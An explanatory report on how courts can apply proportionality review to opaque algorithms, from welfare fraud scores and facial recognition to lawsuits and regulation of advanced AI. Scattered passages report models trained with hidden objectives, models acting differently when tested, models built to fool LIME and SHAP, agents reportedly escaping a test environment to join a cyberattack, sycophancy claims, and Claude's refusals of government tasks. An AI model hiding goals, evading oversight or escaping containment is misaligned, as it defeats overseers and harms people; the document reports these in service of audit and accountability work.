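If a less intrusive alternative must be equally effective, the opaque model is necessary because it catches six frauds that the alternative misses. Under *Bank Mellat*, the agency would struggle to explain why catching 94 frauds is not enough.

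The figures are uncertain. If the agency tried each method on a separate group of claimants, chance alone could easily move the difference by 20 frauds in either direction. The agency can't settle the matter from old files either, because it knows who was cheating only among the people it inspected. It has no results for claimants whom the twelve rules would have picked and the model passed over. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the same difficulty in lending, where a bank learns whether people repay only if it gave them a loan.

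The agency could compare the two methods directly with only a few more inspections than usual. Suppose each method picks 500 claimants and they agree on 400, who include 85 frauds. The model's other 100 picks include 15 frauds and the score's other 100 include 9. The agency can find this out by inspecting all 600 claimants, 100 more than usual. If the two methods were equally good, chance would still divide those 24 frauds at least this unevenly about 31 percent of the time. A court that insists on equal effectiveness would then have to decide whether the claimant must show that there is no gap or the agency must show that there is one.

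Even if the opaque model passes the necessity test, it must also pass the proportionality test. The EDPS treats these as two separate tests and says a measure must satisfy both. When the court assesses fair balance, it should count what the opaque model adds. The model adds six frauds a year, since the agency could have found the other 94 with rules that everyone can read. If an average fraud costs 4,000 euros, the model's advantage is worth 24,000 euros a year.

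Against this, the agency ranks 10,000 people by a method that none of them can check. Most will never notice, and a court that followed the Cardiff judgment might call the effect on each of them negligible. The harm is greater for the 400 innocent people the model flags for inspection, because they can't find out what made them look suspicious or correct a wrong entry before the inspection. The published score would flag six more innocent people, but all 406 could work out why. A court could reasonably find that 24,000 euros does not justify the secrecy. It might decide differently if the published score found only 60 frauds, or if the six extra cases the model catches were planned attacks.

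### Equal, or close enough?

A dispute over this difference ended in deadlock. Upstart, an American lending platform, uses machine learning and unusual data, such as where applicants studied. In December 2020 it agreed with two advocacy groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model for discrimination. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) reports significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants and an alternative model that would probably have narrowed the gap.

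Upstart and the monitor, Relman Colfax, could not agree on how well an alternative model has to perform. The monitor estimated the range within which Upstart's own model was likely to perform, and accepted any alternative whose performance fell inside it. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. It argued that the monitor's approach would sacrifice too much accuracy, which its lenders and investors depend on. Relman Colfax was not persuaded, but conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

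Upstart has a point about statistics, because a direct comparison can detect a smaller difference. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. Relman Colfax warned that lenders might rarely or never adopt less discriminatory models if these had to match the old one's performance exactly. Developers have tuned the existing model to do well on the measure that the comparison uses, so alternatives often score a little lower.

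Relman Colfax also suggests comparing a loss in performance with the loss an institution already tolerates. Some lenders accept a 5 percent decline in a model's performance before they rebuild it, so they can hardly call the same loss unacceptable when it comes from a fairer model. A judge could ask the benefits agency what it did the last time its model's yield fell by six frauds. If it did nothing, catching six more frauds is probably not essential to its work.

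### How thorough can a search be?

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) notes that listing all comparably good models is generally infeasible, except for a few simple types of model. Researchers instead retrain a model many times with different data samples and settings, and keep the accurate versions.

Laufer and colleagues prove that certifying whether a less discriminatory model exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can guarantee a quick answer in every large case. But they also show that a firm with full information about the population can efficiently get very close to the least discriminatory model. In most cases, a model can also be accurate without treating groups unequally. If fraud is more common in one group than another, a perfectly accurate model must flag a larger share of that group, but this conflict between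 accuracy and equal treatment arises only for models far more accurate than most real ones.

Their experiments had mixed results. They retrained models 100 times, picked the version with the smallest gap between groups and tested it on fresh data. In predicting who earns more than 50,000 dollars, this reduced the gap by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Some types became slightly better at the task and others worse. On a smaller set of German credit data, the search produced no significant improvement.

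Claimants can also make an alternative look better than it is. Laufer and colleagues describe a lending rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid, and all new applicants. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and treats every group of new applicants equally, but no bank could use it. A court must therefore ask how an alternative would perform on new people, but by the time of a lawsuit both sides have usually seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues suggest comparing the alternative's complexity with the original's. This favours something like the twelve-rule score, which is too simple to memorise many old cases.

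*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides another statistical test of whether an alternative exists. The test assumes there is none and looks for evidence otherwise. With little data, such a test will often fail to reject that assumption even when it is false. A defendant could present that result as proof that its model is necessary, but a judge should not accept it as proof.

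Searching among models may also miss alternatives that none of the models would produce. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Allocation Multiplicity* that there are more than 3.2 million ways to choose 10 people from 25 who are equally qualified. In a healthcare case study, they found that sampling equally good models missed many less discriminatory ways of allocating places. One reason is that all the models learn from the same data and may misjudge the same people. The benefits agency's model misses about 300 frauds a year, so many other lists of 500 claimants would also contain 100 frauds. The agency can't identify those lists in advance, but it could vary its choices, for instance by choosing some claimants by lottery from everyone above a certain score.

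### Who should do the searching?

Black and colleagues want the developer to search for a less discriminatory model. Building a model already involves trying many versions, so comparing their effects on different groups adds little work. The search is much harder for an outsider. Even with the company's cooperation, the Upstart monitor needed most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend a replacement.

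The main objection is that a search has no natural end, because the next model might always be better. The US housing department put the burden on claimants in 2013, reasoning that this way neither side has to prove a negative. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. A developer may stop when

expected reduction in the gap from one more model ≤ c / b

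where c is the cost of training another model and b is the value of reducing the gap by one unit. If training costs 50 euros and a reduction of one percentage point is worth 5,000 euros, the developer must continue until it expects the next model to gain less than a hundredth of a point. The method produces a statistical guarantee that the developer can show to a court. On the credit and housing data that Hays and colleagues tried, about 60 models were enough to bring the gain from each new one down to hundredths of a percent.

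This largely answers the complaint about endless searching, but the developer chooses b. A company that puts a low value on fairness could stop after a few models and still obtain its certificate, so a court would have to examine that choice. The guarantee also covers only the kind of retraining the developer tried, so a guarantee based on sixty versions of a neural network would not extend to a twelve-rule score.

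Claimants may eventually be able to estimate for themselves the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness that a large model could achieve. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for how that trade-off changes with a model's size. A claimant could train as few as seven small models and use the formula to extrapolate from them to a large one. The claimant would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and the sizes of the disputed model and its training set. So far, Cen and colleagues have tested the method only on artificial data.

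In a rights case, it seems fairest to make the authority show that it searched reasonably for less intrusive systems, including at least one readable model and one that uses less data. The claimant could then point to a specific option the authority overlooked. This fits Strasbourg's rule that the government must justify an interference, and the authority would need records that a careful developer would keep anyway.

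The United States is weakening lenders' legal incentive to search for alternatives. The federal consumer finance regulator decided in April to stop using disparate impact under the main credit discrimination law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the regulator's reading. States can still put pressure on lenders. For example, Massachusetts settled with a student lender that it accused of failing to test its models for discriminatory effects, according to the National Law Review.

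### Would people game the published rules?

An authority can object that the twelve rules would stop working once cheats had read them. The Dutch state gave this reason for keeping SyRI's indicators secret. If the objection is right, it matters much more than the six frauds. If publishing the rules let a quarter of the 94 cheats escape, the score would find about 70 frauds, plus a few among the claimants who took their places on the list, and it would no longer be a close substitute for the opaque model.

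Rudin replies that if people can game a model, its designers probably chose poor measures. Someone who raises their score on a well-designed credit model by paying off debts has become a safer borrower. Similarly, a benefit claimant who declares a second job to avoid a flag has stopped cheating, but one who moves savings into a cousin's account is still cheating and is harder to catch. Whether the objection succeeds depends on the particular rules, and an authority would risk little by publishing those that rely on payroll or tax records. Schufa accepted some risk of gaming when it published the points behind its new score.

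Rudin's reply isn't backed by measurements, and neither is an authority's prediction that people will game published rules. The authority could collect some by publishing the rules for a trial period. A fall from 94 frauds to 70 in one year would be hard to attribute to chance. But publication might have deterred people from cheating rather than helped them evade detection, and the authority would need many random inspections to tell which had happened.

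Even clear evidence of gaming would justify only hiding the twelve rules from claimants, not using a model that a judge can't read. The agency could still show the rules to a judge, who could read them in a few minutes and ask why each one was there.

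## What evidence about a model's behaviour would a court need?

A judge can easily check twelve written rules, but she could study the weights of a large neural network for a year without learning whom it flags. The other evidence she needs depends on which part of the proportionality test is in dispute. A list of names can sometimes settle the main question, although governments and companies fight hardest to protect code and weights.

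### Matching the evidence to the question

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on purpose, training data and changes | Whether the authority follows its published rules, and which alternatives it tried | How the model behaves | Files of the authority and its supplier |
| Test results by group | How often the system errs, and for whom | Whether the same rates hold in use | The test data as well as the summary |
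| Deployment logs | How many people the system affects, and what officials do with its results | Whom it missed | The authority's records |
| Controlled queries | Whether changing one fact changes the result | Behaviour on inputs nobody tried | Query access: submitting inputs and seeing outputs |
| Weights and code | Which model this is, what data enters it, sometimes a hidden rule | Whether it achieves its aim | Inside access |
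| Results from before the system | What the system adds | Whether something else changed at the same time | Old records, or a new trial |

Documents matter most for assessing legality and the legitimate aim. Test results and logs help a court assess suitability and fair balance, and a comparison with earlier practice also helps it assess necessity. Controlled queries are the best way to find out whether a model uses a fact it should not.

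An expert can produce some of this evidence years after the decision by querying the model, if the authority kept a copy. But nobody can reconstruct a log that was never kept. An early order to preserve records may therefore help a claimant more than an order to disclose code.

### Fifteen thousand extra names in Buenos Aires

In 2019, Buenos Aires began using live facial recognition to find people wanted by the courts. The software took identity numbers from a national list of wanted people, fetched the matching photographs from the national identity register and compared them with faces passing the city's cameras. *Controles al reconocimiento facial* (Abel, 2026) describes the whole process as automatic and unmonitored. ODIA, a digital rights group, sued in 2020, and the human rights organisation CELS joined the case. CELS cited a city document in reporting that 1,648 people were brought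 before the courts and 141 were wrongly detained.

The appeal judgment, the Cámara de Apelaciones en lo CATyRC's *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino* (2023), records that the city blamed the list rather than the software. The city argued that courts had sent in faulty warrants and clerks had entered data wrongly. It could not explain how the software identified people, because that was in the source code, which the developer would not reveal. The city had bought licences for a service and did not own the program.

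If the city was right about the cause, a laboratory test of the matching software might have found nothing wrong. If a clerk mistypes one digit of an identity number, the software fetches a stranger's photograph, matches it correctly to the stranger's face and alerts the police. An expert has to trace each step from the warrant to the arrest to find this fault. The appeal judges recognised this and said that any check must cover both the algorithm and the list.

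The first-instance court opened the evidence stage on 31 May 2022. According to *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022), an officer of the Airport Security Police delivered an expert report on 8 July. The main finding, according to Amnistía Internacional's *Estado de vigilancia* (2026), was that the city had loaded 15,459 people who were not on the wanted list into the search engine, so no court had authorised the police to look for them. The proceedings also established that the city had made almost ten million requests for biometric data, although the list held no more than 40,000 people.

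The ten million requests sound worse than the 15,459 names but are weaker evidence, because a system that fetched the same 40,000 photographs on each of 250 days would make just as many. The names are much harder to explain away, and they could be found by comparing two lists, without understanding the model.

### Uncertainty that counts against both sides

The first-instance judge ruled against the city in September 2022. On appeal in April 2023, the city lost its bid to restart the system. The appeal judges agreed that the city's use of the system was unconstitutional, as CELS (2023) announced, but they did not strike down the legislation because they thought it premature to declare the law itself unconstitutional.

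The judges reasoned that a court cannot apply the proportionality test in the abstract. The law provided for a legislative oversight commission, a register of systems and checks by the city's ombudsman, but these were not yet working properly, so nobody knew how the system would perform under proper control. CELS had argued that the police had milder ways of finding fugitives, but the judges wanted certainty before they struck down a law that almost two thirds of the city's legislators had approved.

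The judges dealt with discrimination in a similar way. CELS had not proved that the software was worse at recognising women or people with darker skin, but witness evidence indicated that some technical information had never been disclosed. The judges ordered the oversight bodies to test whether the software affected people differently according to their personal characteristics. The city could not switch the system back on until those bodies had finished testing.

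The same lack of evidence led the court to uphold the law and kept the cameras' software switched off. Separating the law from its use in this way is sensible when a court doubts a system but cannot yet prove the fault, because the authority then has a reason to run the test. In The Hague, by contrast, the court struck down the SyRI legislation because evidence about the system was missing.

The order could not give the city access that its contract did not include. Costa, in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, finds that the ruling overlooked professional secrecy and the procurement of the software. Abel reports that the supplier later said it could not provide any data either, because it only resold licences for another company's product.

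Abel also reports that a court has lifted the suspension on condition that somebody can audit the system, and that the type of audit is still under discussion. The simplest option is to compare inputs with outputs. A second would examine the data and its effects on privacy, and the most thorough would separate the system's modules and test each one. The city also wants a new supplier, and under its plan judges would request each profile to be loaded. That would do more to prevent a repeat of the 15,459 unauthorised names than any audit of the matching software, but the new supplier's model would need its own test for bias.

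### What queries can miss

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that query access should be the minimum for any audit of a trained model. Query access gives the auditor concrete evidence about the particular system and works the same way however the model works internally. It also exposes less of the owner's property than stronger access would. For the Buenos Aires test, query access would be enough, provided the testers had photographs of people whose identity and characteristics they knew.

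Querying a model is a weaker way to find rare behaviour. Suppose the benefits agency's fraud model adds 30 points for an unusual combination of nationality, age and address shared by only two of its 100,000 claimants. An expert who tests 10,000 random files has about an 81 percent chance of never triggering this rule. An expert who can open the model may find it in minutes if the model consists of decision trees.

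Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, make the general case for giving auditors access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. With the weights, auditors can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, study its internal workings and retrain it to see what it can do. With training data and internal test results, they can also work out where to look for problems.

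A later experiment, reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), supports this. Anthropic researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The experiment does not show how much the weights and the training data each helped, and four teams is a very small sample.

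Some recent general-purpose models also behave differently when they appear to be under test.

Whether a claimant's expert needs access to the model's internals depends on the claim. If she challenges the system as a whole, querying the model may be enough, because queries measure averages well and a rule that affects two people in 100,000 hardly changes the fair balance. But her expert needs inside access if she is one of those two people, or if she suspects that somebody put the rule there on purpose.

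### Explanations that flatter the model

The owner of an unreadable model may offer the court an explanation produced by a second program. One especially common method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016. It makes many slightly altered copies of a person's file and runs each one through the model to get a score. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, giving more importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation.

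SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a score among the facts behind it. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work:

influence of fact i = average of [v(S and i) − v(S)] over all orders of revealing the facts

where S is the set of facts revealed before i, and v is the model's average score when it has only those facts. Suppose the agency's model gives 20 points when it knows nothing about a claimant, 50 when it knows only that she has moved twice, 30 when it knows only her district, and 90 when it knows both. The moves add 30 points if they come first and 60 if they come second, an average of 45. The district adds 10 or 40, an average of 25. Together with the starting 20 points, this makes 90.

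The calculation is less objective than it looks, because a model usually cannot run with a fact missing. The program has to fill the gap with other claimants' data, and somebody has to choose those claimants. If the agency chooses only people from the same district, swapping in their districts changes nothing, so the district's calculated influence falls from 25 to zero, even though the model and the claimant's score have not changed. Bordt and colleagues argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that choices like this make such explanations unsuitable when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests, as in a lawsuit.

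An owner can also manipulate the explanations. Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built models that relied on race or another sensitive attribute in real cases. The altered files that the two methods create often look unnatural, so the models could detect them and switch to a harmless rule, and the explanations then showed the harmless factor. Aïvodji and colleagues, in *Fairwashing* (2019), left the unfair model unchanged and searched for a simple set of rules that mostly agreed with it but looked fairer. The owner could present those rules as an account of how the model works.

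These studies show that deception is possible, but they don't show that companies practise it, and an honest explanation can still help an expert decide what to test. A court that orders a ranking of factors, as the one in Wiesbaden did, should also require the company to state its method and its comparison group. An expert can then check the ranking against realistic files. If the explanation attributes 45 points to the moves, removing them should usually lower the score substantially. If it doesn't, the company should explain why.

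### Lyrics, watermarks and chat logs

Some of the most detailed fact-finding about models has come from copyright cases, where both sides can afford it. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), a collecting society that represents songwriters sued because ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data, ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex, and concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics.

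The court inferred what was inside the model from its answers to queries and one fact about its training, and did not need anyone to locate a lyric in the weights. A court could reason similarly about a fraud score that keeps changing when an expert alters only the postcode.

*Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), in the High Court in London, shows that querying a model cannot establish every fact a court may need. Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about the training of the image generator Stable Diffusion because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom, which the model's outputs could not have revealed. The judge rejected the remaining copyright claim because the model's weights did not store copies of Getty's photographs. The Munich court considered different models and evidence, so its finding of fact does not necessarily conflict with the London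 court's.

Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim because some early versions of the generator had put imitations of Getty's watermarks on pictures. It could not prove that later versions did this. A claimant who challenges last year's decision by testing this year's fraud-detection model faces the same difficulty.

The *New York Times* case against OpenAI concerns the difference between what a model can do and what it does for ordinary users. The newspaper produced examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles, and OpenAI replied that the newspaper had obtained them with manipulative prompts. In 2025, a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A district judge upheld the second order in January 2026, despite OpenAI's objection that almost all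 the conversations had nothing to do with the case.

That objection applies to most random samples and does not justify using a small one. If one conversation in a million repeated an article, 20 million conversations would contain about 20 examples, while a sample of 20,000 would probably contain none. A large sample does, however, intrude on the privacy of users who were not parties to the case. A welfare agency's logs contain more sensitive information than many chats, so a court should have an expert analyse them on the agency's premises and report only totals.

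### Who examines the model, and who pays?

When each side hires its own expert, a judge may decline to choose between them, as happened in the Cardiff case. Appointing a single expert, as the court in Vienna did, avoids this problem, but the court has to choose someone independent. In Buenos Aires, the examiner came from another police force, and two officers of the City Police attended as technical observers. CELS had asked for the ombudsman's data protection centre to take part as well.

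Cost is a bigger obstacle. The New York Times Company reported spending 10.8 million dollars on its AI litigation in 2024, and a person who has just lost her benefits cannot spend a thousandth of that. Paying for her own tests would also be wasteful, because the next claimant would need largely the same ones. A court or regulator could appoint one expert for each version of a system, bill the authority and make the results available in every later case.

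Authorities may still resist disclosure, arguing that it would help cheats or overburden officials. Warthon (2024), in *Restricting access to AI decision-making in the public interest*, points out that under EU law such a restriction on the right of access must also pass a proportionality test. Warthon adds that, under the EU court's passenger-data ruling, people should be able to review the evidence behind a decision, including the criteria and how the program applied them. A judge can therefore ask whether a narrower form of secrecy would protect the system about as well. Publishing error rates for each group reveals little that a cheat could use, though publishing the threshold might reveal a good deal.

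### Is it the same model?

Even a perfect test is of no use to a court if the agency tested a different model from the one it used. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists fidelity to how the system would behave in practice as a strength of query audits, but they have this strength only if the auditor queries the system in use. The tested model and the one in use can differ without anyone intending it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the outputs of 31 commercial access points to Meta's openly available language models with those of the original weights, and found detectable differences in 11.

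A cryptographic hash function gives a court an inexpensive way to check that the model it examines is the one the agency deployed. The function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same one. On the day the model goes into use, the agency calculates the fingerprint of its weights, code and threshold and deposits it with a regulator, which learns nothing about the model from it. In a dispute, the agency gives the file to the court's expert, who recalculates the fingerprint and compares the two.

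This proves that the agency has produced the file it committed to, but not that its computers ran that file. To check, the expert can rerun a random sample of logged cases and see whether the scores match. If a different model produced 10 percent of the scores, and its results differ noticeably, a sample of 50 cases would miss this only about once in 200 times. If it produced 1 percent, the expert would need about 300 cases for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. The agency should also deposit fingerprints of its logs, or somebody could rewrite them to match the file's scores.

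More advanced methods can prove that a committed model produced a particular score without revealing the model. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) proposed using such proofs to hold automated decisions to account. Producing a proof takes much more computing than producing the score, which is a smaller problem for a fraud-scoring model than for a large neural network. A proof also shows only that the agency followed its own procedure, so it can be valid even if the model is biased.

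### A file for the benefits agency

The hypothetical benefits agency scores 100,000 people a year, flags 5,000 of them and finds 1,000 cheats. To defend the system in court, it should be able to produce at least the following evidence.

| What the agency supplies | What the court can assess with it |
|---|---|
| The published rules, the aim, and a dated note of who set the threshold and why | Legality and legitimate aim |
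| A list of every fact the model receives, and a description of the old cases it learned from | Whether the agency uses more data than it needs |
| A fingerprint of each version, with its threshold and dates of use | Whether the other evidence concerns the right model |
| The outcomes of all 5,000 investigations, and of 1,000 more among randomly chosen unflagged claimants | Whether the score finds fraud, and how much it misses |
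| False alerts by district, sex and country of birth | Who bears the burden |
| An independent tester's results from changing those three facts in realistic files | Whether they affect the score directly |
| A log of what staff did after each flag, and how often they disagreed with it | How a flag affects a family, and whether human review is genuine |
| Results from before the score, and from a short published list of rules | Whether something less intrusive would do |

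Much of this evidence would come from routine record-keeping. The agency could use the purchase contract to require the supplier to keep its share of the records, which Buenos Aires failed to do. A facial recognition bill from Argentina's lower house (Cámara de Diputados, 2025) would require suppliers to document their training data, settings and performance, and would bar them from invoking trade secrecy against an independent audit.

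The random investigations are the main burden, since they add a fifth to the agency's caseload and bother about 990 innocent people, so they should begin with no more than a letter. They would find about ten cheats, giving a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 450 to 1,750 cheats missed by the score each year. That range is too wide to choose between two good models, but it would disprove a claim that the system catches nearly all fraud.

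If an item is missing, the court should count its absence against the agency on the question it was needed to resolve. An agency that never checked unflagged claimants cannot show that its score is better than random selection, although it may still prove that it followed its published rules. Losing the model itself is more serious, because nobody could then test how the model would have scored the claimant if she had been born elsewhere.

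## Could litigation constrain advanced AI?

A court can measure how well a fraud score serves its one purpose, but the most capable AI models have no single purpose. One model may write software, answer medical questions and work for hours as an agent, using tools to carry out a task with little supervision. Private companies build these models, and much of the harm people fear from them has not happened yet.

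The proportionality test is harder to apply to general-purpose models made by companies. Human rights law mainly binds states, so a person harmed by a company's model cannot sue the company in the European Court of Human Rights. She has to sue the state for failing to protect her, or sue the company under ordinary law, such as negligence. A court also cannot decide whether a general-purpose model is suitable without first identifying a purpose to judge it against. It can more easily judge the suitability of a government order restricting the model, because the order has an aim. If the company challenges the order, the court reviews the restriction, and the rights at stake are the company's.

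Courts would also have less evidence. The hypothetical benefits agency could learn its error rate from 5,000 investigations, but nobody has a sample of AI catastrophes. Governments often treat advanced AI as a matter of national security, and judges tend to defer to them on such matters. Courts are slow as well. OQ's complaint about her Schufa score took seven years, while AI companies replace their models within months.

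### Suing a state that has not regulated

Under the European Convention, a state can violate people's rights by doing nothing, because it has positive obligations, or duties to protect people against harm by others. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the Strasbourg court held Turkey responsible for a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the danger two years earlier.

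Two climate rulings extended this reasoning to a diffuse, long-term risk. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the state to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25 percent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020. In *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), the Strasbourg court found that Switzerland had violated Article 8 because its climate rules had critical gaps, including the lack of a carbon budget or similar limit on national emissions. The court left Switzerland wide latitude in choosing its methods but less in deciding whether to set adequate targets.

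A claimant could argue by analogy that a state must have some working rules for advanced AI. Under the Strasbourg court's approach to causation, she would need to prove only that reasonable measures had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not that regulation would have prevented the harm. A court could also require a regulatory framework without designing one, as the Strasbourg court did for Switzerland.

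The analogy is weaker on the facts. The Dutch judges had a standard to apply because climate scientists had worked out how far developed countries needed to cut emissions, and governments had repeatedly endorsed the resulting range. AI has international expert reports but no agreed safety target that a judge could hold a government to. The rubbish tip case is a closer parallel if a state has ignored a specific warning about a specific system.

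Standing is another obstacle. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the court rejected the complaints of four individual women but let their association sue, citing the special features of climate change. An AI safety group would have to persuade it to extend that exception. Dutch law already lets organisations sue in the general interest, as the SyRI coalition did, so a national court may be a better place to start.

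The claim would also not reach most of the leading developers, because they are American or Chinese and neither country belongs to the Convention. The US Constitution generally gives people no right to state protection against private harm. European states can control what companies sell in Europe, but they already have the EU's AI Act and would argue that it fulfils their duty. The claim seems most promising against a government that has rules but does not enforce them.

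### Suing the developer

Suits against developers avoid these difficulties because they don't rely on human rights law. An American court can ask whether a company was careless, sold a defective product or misled its customers.

In November 2025, seven suits in California accused OpenAI of releasing its model GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on how ChatGPT treats minors and on its "sycophancy", or tendency to tell users what they want to hear, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Tech Policy Press reported that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially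 for children, when it was not. OpenAI says its protections for young users lead the industry.

Courts are well equipped for cases about harm from a chatbot because the harm has already happened to a particular person and there is usually a record of the conversation. Internal emails can show what the company knew. Judges can also order a developer to hand over millions of chats, as copyright cases have shown.

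Damages may be too small to constrain AI companies much. The technology news site TNW (2026) points to social media litigation as the model, in which juries in New Mexico and California awarded a combined 381 million dollars against Meta and Google in March 2026. eWeek reports that OpenAI's planned share offering could value it at nearly a trillion dollars. At that valuation, a verdict of the same size would cost OpenAI about 0.04 percent of its value. Thousands of claims would add up to much more, and a court order to change the product could matter more than damages.

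These suits mostly concern chatbots already in use. A claim about the dangers of an unreleased model would look more like the response to OpenAI's security breach in July 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of states that demands transparency about the breach and contends that the model operated without adequate safeguards, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

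A breach like this leaves identifiable victims and logs, so a court could handle it much as it handles an industrial accident. Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent the next breach. But the deterrent stops growing once damages exceed a company's assets, so a judgment worth ten times those assets deters it no more than one that bankrupts it. Nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

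### Challenging an order under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

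A company can ask the EU courts to annul such a decision. The judges would apply the proportionality test, because the decision limits the company's freedom under the Charter to conduct a business. Unlike the SyRI judges, they would have a file compiled by a regulator that had been able to examine the system. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the CJEU said that judges reviewing complex assessments must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusions. A judge can do much of this even if she cannot test the system herself.

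The Act already leads companies to produce documents that a court could use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company's practices relate to the Act's code of practice and to a Californian law on advanced AI. It covers risks such as cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. If OpenAI later departed from the framework, a regulator could cite it.

However, judicial review under the Act mainly protects companies from the regulator. A developer can challenge an order it receives, but a citizen who thinks the Commission has been too lenient usually cannot bring a challenge, because EU law requires a decision to concern her directly and individually. Such litigation can therefore easily weaken an order but can rarely force the Commission to issue one.

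The Act also generally excludes research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore defend an order to withdraw a released model much more easily than an order to stop training a new one.

### Two rulings on one company

The AI developer Anthropic has already gone to court to defend limits on what its models may do. The US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, wanted to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the department designated the company a "supply chain risk" under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

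Anthropic won in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), which the Northern District of California decided on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had feared that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after delivery, but the judge found it undisputed that the company had no such access. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

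The government's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. The judge compared this claim with officials' actions. Days before the designation, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated the company as essential to national security. Immediately after the designation, the department was still pursuing a contract with it. She concluded that officials were unlawfully punishing Anthropic for its criticism.

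A month later, Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute at issue contains something close to the European necessity test. It required the department to determine in writing that excluding the company was necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Two of the three judges upheld the exclusion. They pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users, and that the two sides had disagreed about Claude's use in a military operation then under way. They also held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

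The courts applied different statutes, so the rulings do not conflict on every point. They differ most in how closely they examined the government's security claim. Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference but tested its account against its conduct. The Washington judges had already declined to suspend the exclusion in April. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

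The judges also described the model's refusals differently. Lin discussed an incident at the Centers for Disease Control, the federal public health agency, which had been using Claude's ordinary commercial version. The military had a separate version, on which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contract terms. An expert could have settled part of this by giving the military version a list of authorised tasks and counting its refusals. But the test could not have shown what a later version would do, and the department feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design", in the majority's words (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

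Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the statute covered covert sabotage, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar criticism. The majority looked at what the company does, not why. On that reading, a developer that openly restricts how the government may use its model risks exclusion for doing so.

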